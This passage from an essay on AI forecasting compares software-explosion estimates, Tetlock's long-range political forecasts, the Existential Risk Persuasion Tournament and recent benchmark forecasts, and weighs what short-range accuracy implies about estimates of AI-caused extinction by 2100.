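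Davidson and Houlden translate that into about six years of progress in eight months, and the next stage of the scenario into ten years of progress within 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of anything faster. The two methods' estimates therefore overlap, but both depend on someone's judgement of how hard it is to go beyond the best human. AI 2027 estimates how long people would take to do this, while Davidson and Houlden estimate how much efficiency is left to find.

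Other forecasters disagree by far more. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. In 2014, Nick Bostrom considered it plausible that AI could go from human-level to superintelligent within days or weeks. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had argued for "months or years, or days or seconds", drawing on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth.

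Davidson and Houlden also need human data to convert better AI researchers into an equivalent number of ordinary ones. Another commenter objected that perhaps no number of ordinary people could match a mind that had understood the whole internet. Davidson explained that he measures how much a small improvement in ability helps among humans and assumes that every further improvement of that size will help as much. If each improvement multiplies research speed by 1.5, ten multiply it by about 58, but if the true factor is 1.3, ten multiply it by only about 14. It would be hard to tell these two factors apart from a few observations of humans, but the gap between the resulting estimates grows with every improvement beyond the human range.

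### What measured speed-ups can show

Companies can already measure whether AI helps their researchers work faster, which is evidence about the initial speed-up. If they also record how much research effort goes into each improvement, they can learn about r. They can't learn much about the limits from either measurement until software gets close to them.

The model can show how little. The table shows how long the first year's worth and the first three years' worth of progress would take. It uses the median values for everything except the distance, and counts a year of overall progress as eight doublings of software, which follows from Davidson and Houlden's other figures.

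| Distance to the limits | First year's worth of progress | First three years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 2.7 months | 9.3 months |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 2.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 2.7 months | 6.9 months |
| No limit | 2.7 months | 6.2 months |

The times in the first column differ by about two days. A company that fully automated its research and measured its progress perfectly for almost three months would learn almost nothing about whether the limits were close or infinitely far away. The nearest limit would begin to show after three years' worth of progress, but a low r or a shortage of computing power for experiments could cause the same slowdown. Today's systems automate only part of the work, so measurements of their effect are even less informative.

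Progress establishes a minimum distance to the upper limit. Suppose a forecaster begins with the log-uniform prior from 1 to 100 orders of magnitude and then sees software improve by three. She can rule out any distance below three, which raises the probability that the original distance was more than ten from 50% to 66%. But she can never learn from continued progress where the upper limit is.

Davidson thinks someone could substantially improve his estimate of the limits by spending a week on research and interviews with experts. More interviews might reveal an advantage he missed or show that two on his list overlap, but they would not give the experts feedback on the sizes they guess. A more promising suggestion from his exchange with Finnveden is that researchers could train the best model they can today with only as much computing power as GPT-2 used, then estimate how much computing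 power the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it. This would measure gains in ability from a fixed amount of computation, the kind that Davidson and Houlden's range describes, and give forecasters at least one outcome to check their guesses against.

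## How base rates, trends and expert judgement have scored

Psychologists have been scoring forecasts of political events since the 1980s and forecasts of AI for several years, but nobody can score a guess about the limits of AI software yet. They have tested fixed base rates, extrapolated trends, crowds and specialists. A method that does well on one kind of question often does badly on another, so a claim that "experts" or "outside views" have a good record means little unless we know which test it refers to.

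### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In the late twentieth century, Tetlock asked political and economic specialists for the probabilities of events one, three or five years ahead, on an 11-point scale from 0 to 1. Only some of the events fell within a specialist's own field, so he could compare specialists with well-educated outsiders. He could also compare both with a rule that repeated the base rate. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

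The specialists struggled to do better than the outsiders, or to beat the base-rate rule on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Kahneman and Klein cited this finding. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated it. The specialists did better than random guessing, and the main study covered forecasts of only up to five years, so it did not test longer ones.

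Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead, and by 2022 he could check their answers. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and confirm it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance, whereas nobody could be expected to predict who would be the American president in 25 years. They left out countries like Iceland because such easy cases would have made anyone look skilled.

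The scores below use the halved Brier scale, on which lower scores are better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero.

| Question | Share that happened | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
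| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage, because it used frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was half the rule's. On average, they gave a 72% probability to countries that went nuclear within that time, compared with the generalists' 52%, and 9% to countries that did not, compared with 13%. The specialists' forecasts above 50% were also more reliable, with 23% of them wrong, compared with 45% of the generalists'.

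Specialist knowledge made no measurable difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is far better understood than the politics of border changes. They also think that four questions might reproduce most of the nuclear specialists' judgements: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could make it stop. This small causal model would explain how the specialists beat the base rate, but nobody has scored it separately.

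The nuclear result also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the statistical tests count each country several times, once for every date. Sceptics have suggested that the specialists gained their lead on easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists were also ahead on the three countries that went nuclear, which addresses that objection but still rests on only three countries.

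In both fields, averaging enough forecasts beat the typical individual and the base-rate rule, and the benefit was largest at 25 years.

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But 25 years without nuclear use was only about 1.1 times as likely on the specialists' figures (0.89/0.82), so it is hardly evidence that they understood the danger better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, at 0.85 against 0.73.

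One recommendation is to score such questions by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. On the halved Brier scale, someone who gave 1% to a catastrophe that then happened scores 0.98, and someone who gave it 5% scores 0.90, almost as bad. On the logarithmic scale, the penalties are 4.6 and 3.0, so a forecaster has much more reason to distinguish a small chance from a tiny one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

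The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts of catastrophe from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts on the various risks and 80 superforecasters took part. The superforecasters had earned that name through accuracy on short-range questions, usually without special knowledge of the subject.

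*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast first alone, then in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and later in merged groups where each side could argue with the other and revise. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030, and participants also had an incentive to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

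Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that experts would supply the knowledge in this design, superforecasters would supply the skill with probabilities, and the two groups would converge on good estimates. But in the published results, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of debate did little to close the gap, and the organisers admitted they could not explain why people with an incentive to persuade each other had failed.

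Several people who said they had taken part offered explanations in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, which he said he was not, and reported that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another thought that most participants who worried about AI had a superficial grasp of machine learning. A biology expert said he had adopted the others' figures on AI because he had little to add, and that he could not defend his own high estimates for biological risks partly because the rules barred him from sharing dangerous details. Nobody has verified these accounts, and people with a grievance may be more likely to comment. But if the accounts are typical, many participants never had the debate that was supposed to change their minds, and the lack of agreement is weaker evidence of how stubborn well-informed people are.

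### How the tournament's short-range forecasts scored

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

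| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they are far from independent, because the same advances in language models drove all four. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is about 2.5.

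On all the short-range questions together, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. One reason is that the experts forecast faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which happened to be right for AI but wrong for climate technology. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

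Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Predicting no change works very well on such questions but would have failed badly on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Members of the educated public did far worse than either group, so expertise and forecasting skill both helped.

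*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters working for the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. However, image-recognition systems improved more slowly than forecast at resisting deliberate attempts to fool them.

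### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from AI Digest's survey about 2025 with what happened. The starting figures for the benchmarks include o3's results. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less of it, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

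| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 matches the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
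| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This crowd predicted benchmarks well, so the tournament's errors were avoidable. But the crowd was forecasting less than a year ahead, and most of its members followed AI closely and expected a lot from it.

Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the overestimate for SWE-bench. Epoch AI doubted this, because analyses at the time had found error rates of only 5% to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem legitimately might have scored no more than about 84%.

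Trend extrapolation would have helped with Cybench, where some respondents ignored the trend because the tasks looked hard. It would not have been enough to forecast revenue accurately. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

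METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Many forecasters rely on the trend in this "time horizon", which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so another year at that rate would have given a little over three hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days, before a correction that lowered the newest values somewhat. At that rate, the one-hour horizon would have grown to 17 hours in a year, which is more than METR measured. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to choose a starting date, much as one who uses base rates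 has to choose a reference class, and here the choice changes a one-year forecast fivefold.

The Institute's expert panel has also mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert forecast that the best model in 2026 would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and that the figure would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Earlier models had each solved just one, and three between them. With so few problems, the sampling error is about 12 percentage points. This makes the score an unreliable measure of ability, but the experts were asked to forecast the score,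 and their median forecast was about five years too late.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of December, about twice the panel's medians, but the trend could also stall.

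Some of the panel's longer-range forecasts may also resolve early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. One of these open questions in mathematics concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI had claimed a result on those equations in September. If mathematicians accept it as substantial progress towards the prize, the event will have happened some 14 years before the panel's deadline. The 60% covers any date up to 2040, so an early result would not refute it, but few panellists can have expected one so soon.

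Some prominent forecasts of fast progress were wrong in the other direction. When Kokotajlo's team graded the AI 2027 scenario against the events of 2025, they found that measurable progress had been slower than the scenario described. Its main claims are about 2027 and later, so nobody can grade those yet. It is also hard to say what forecast the scenario makes. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. Changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, and an event's most likely year can easily be well before its median.

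Lifland gives another reason not to grade a scenario line by line. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include an extraordinary event, although the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. The team therefore included some details it thought unlikely, to keep the story from being too calm. A critic can fairly count those details as misses only if the team presented them as probable.

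Metaculus's dates for general AI have also moved later at times. In July 2026 its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A date that moves later counts against a forecaster only if it moves faster than her own probabilities implied. Someone who gives an event a steady 10% chance each year always has a median about six and a half years away, so her median date moves one year later for every year that passes without the event. Under Gott's rule, it moves two years later.

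Over the same period the Institute's panel raised its expectations. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved over those nine months of news about AI, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had barely changed each other's views. The superforecasters also now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Answers to the panel's longer questions should be read with some caution, because several of these questions depend on the panellists' own later judgement of what happened. After the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, a reader showed that the Institute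 had misreported the answers to one such question, and it revised its report.

### What the scores imply about 2100

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed tournaments that would use short-range accuracy to advance debates about the distant future. This is attractive because it avoids waiting until 2100 to learn whom to believe. The nuclear forecasts offer some support, because the specialists' lead at ten years persisted at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of errors over time and extended it. On that projection, nuclear specialists forecasting a century ahead would still beat a constant forecast of 50%, while forecasts of borders would become no better than 50% after about 50 years. But a constant 50% is easy to beat when most of the events never happen, and the curve is based on three horizons.

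Tetlock and colleagues add that anyone who gives a track record no weight must be certain that some break has destroyed its value. That is right, but the weight can still be very small. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-term risk were all close to zero. We therefore cannot use those accuracy scores to choose between 3% and 0.4%, even if we trust accurate forecasters completely, because accurate forecasters were on both sides. The result was similar in 1997, when the nuclear specialists saw less danger of nuclear war than the generalists over ten years, but the two groups' averages over a century were 40% and 42%.

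The superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are a more specific reason for doubt. If they gave a low figure for extinction because they expected AI to improve slowly, and it has improved quickly, they ought to raise the figure, but how much depends on why it was low. Suppose a forecaster's 0.4% comes from a 50% chance that very capable AI arrives by 2100 and a 0.8% chance that it then kills everyone. If she became certain that it would arrive, her total would only double, to 0.8%. That change alone could bring her to 3% only if she had originally given such AI no more than a 13% chance of arriving this century. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave a median of 80% to general AI by 2100. They are not necessarily the same people, but their median suggests that most of the gap concerns what capable machines would do, which benchmarks do not measure.

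Someone worried about AI can reply that the two parts of the calculation are connected. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, and Steinhardt's results suggest that robustness improved more slowly than forecast while ability improved faster. A group surprised by how much AI could do may also be wrong about how much harm it could do. In a small example from AI Digest's survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had argued that models could not give untrained people meaningful help.

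Three quarters of those respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so they were already very worried and still underrated a particular danger. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately on that survey as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that some people expect a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards such machines, so they can still forecast high benchmark scores.

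The experts' higher estimates also have problems. People who fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, and their careers may then depend on others sharing the fear. The climate experts' forecasts also show that people who know a field can expect too much of it. I would give the AI experts more weight on what AI will be able to do in the next few years, because they did better on that in 2022. On extinction, I don't see that the scores favour either group.

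Waiting until 2100 will do little to settle this disagreement. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability only about 1.03 times the experts' (0.996 against 0.97), and if it does not, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Conditional forecasts may be more useful. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance, and how it would affect society, if certain hypothetical events occurred. When one of those events does occur, each person's new forecast can be compared with her earlier answer to see whether she changed her mind as much as she said she would.

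More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, whereas if he doesn't, the superforecasters' probability will have been only about 1.1 times the experts' (99% against 91%).
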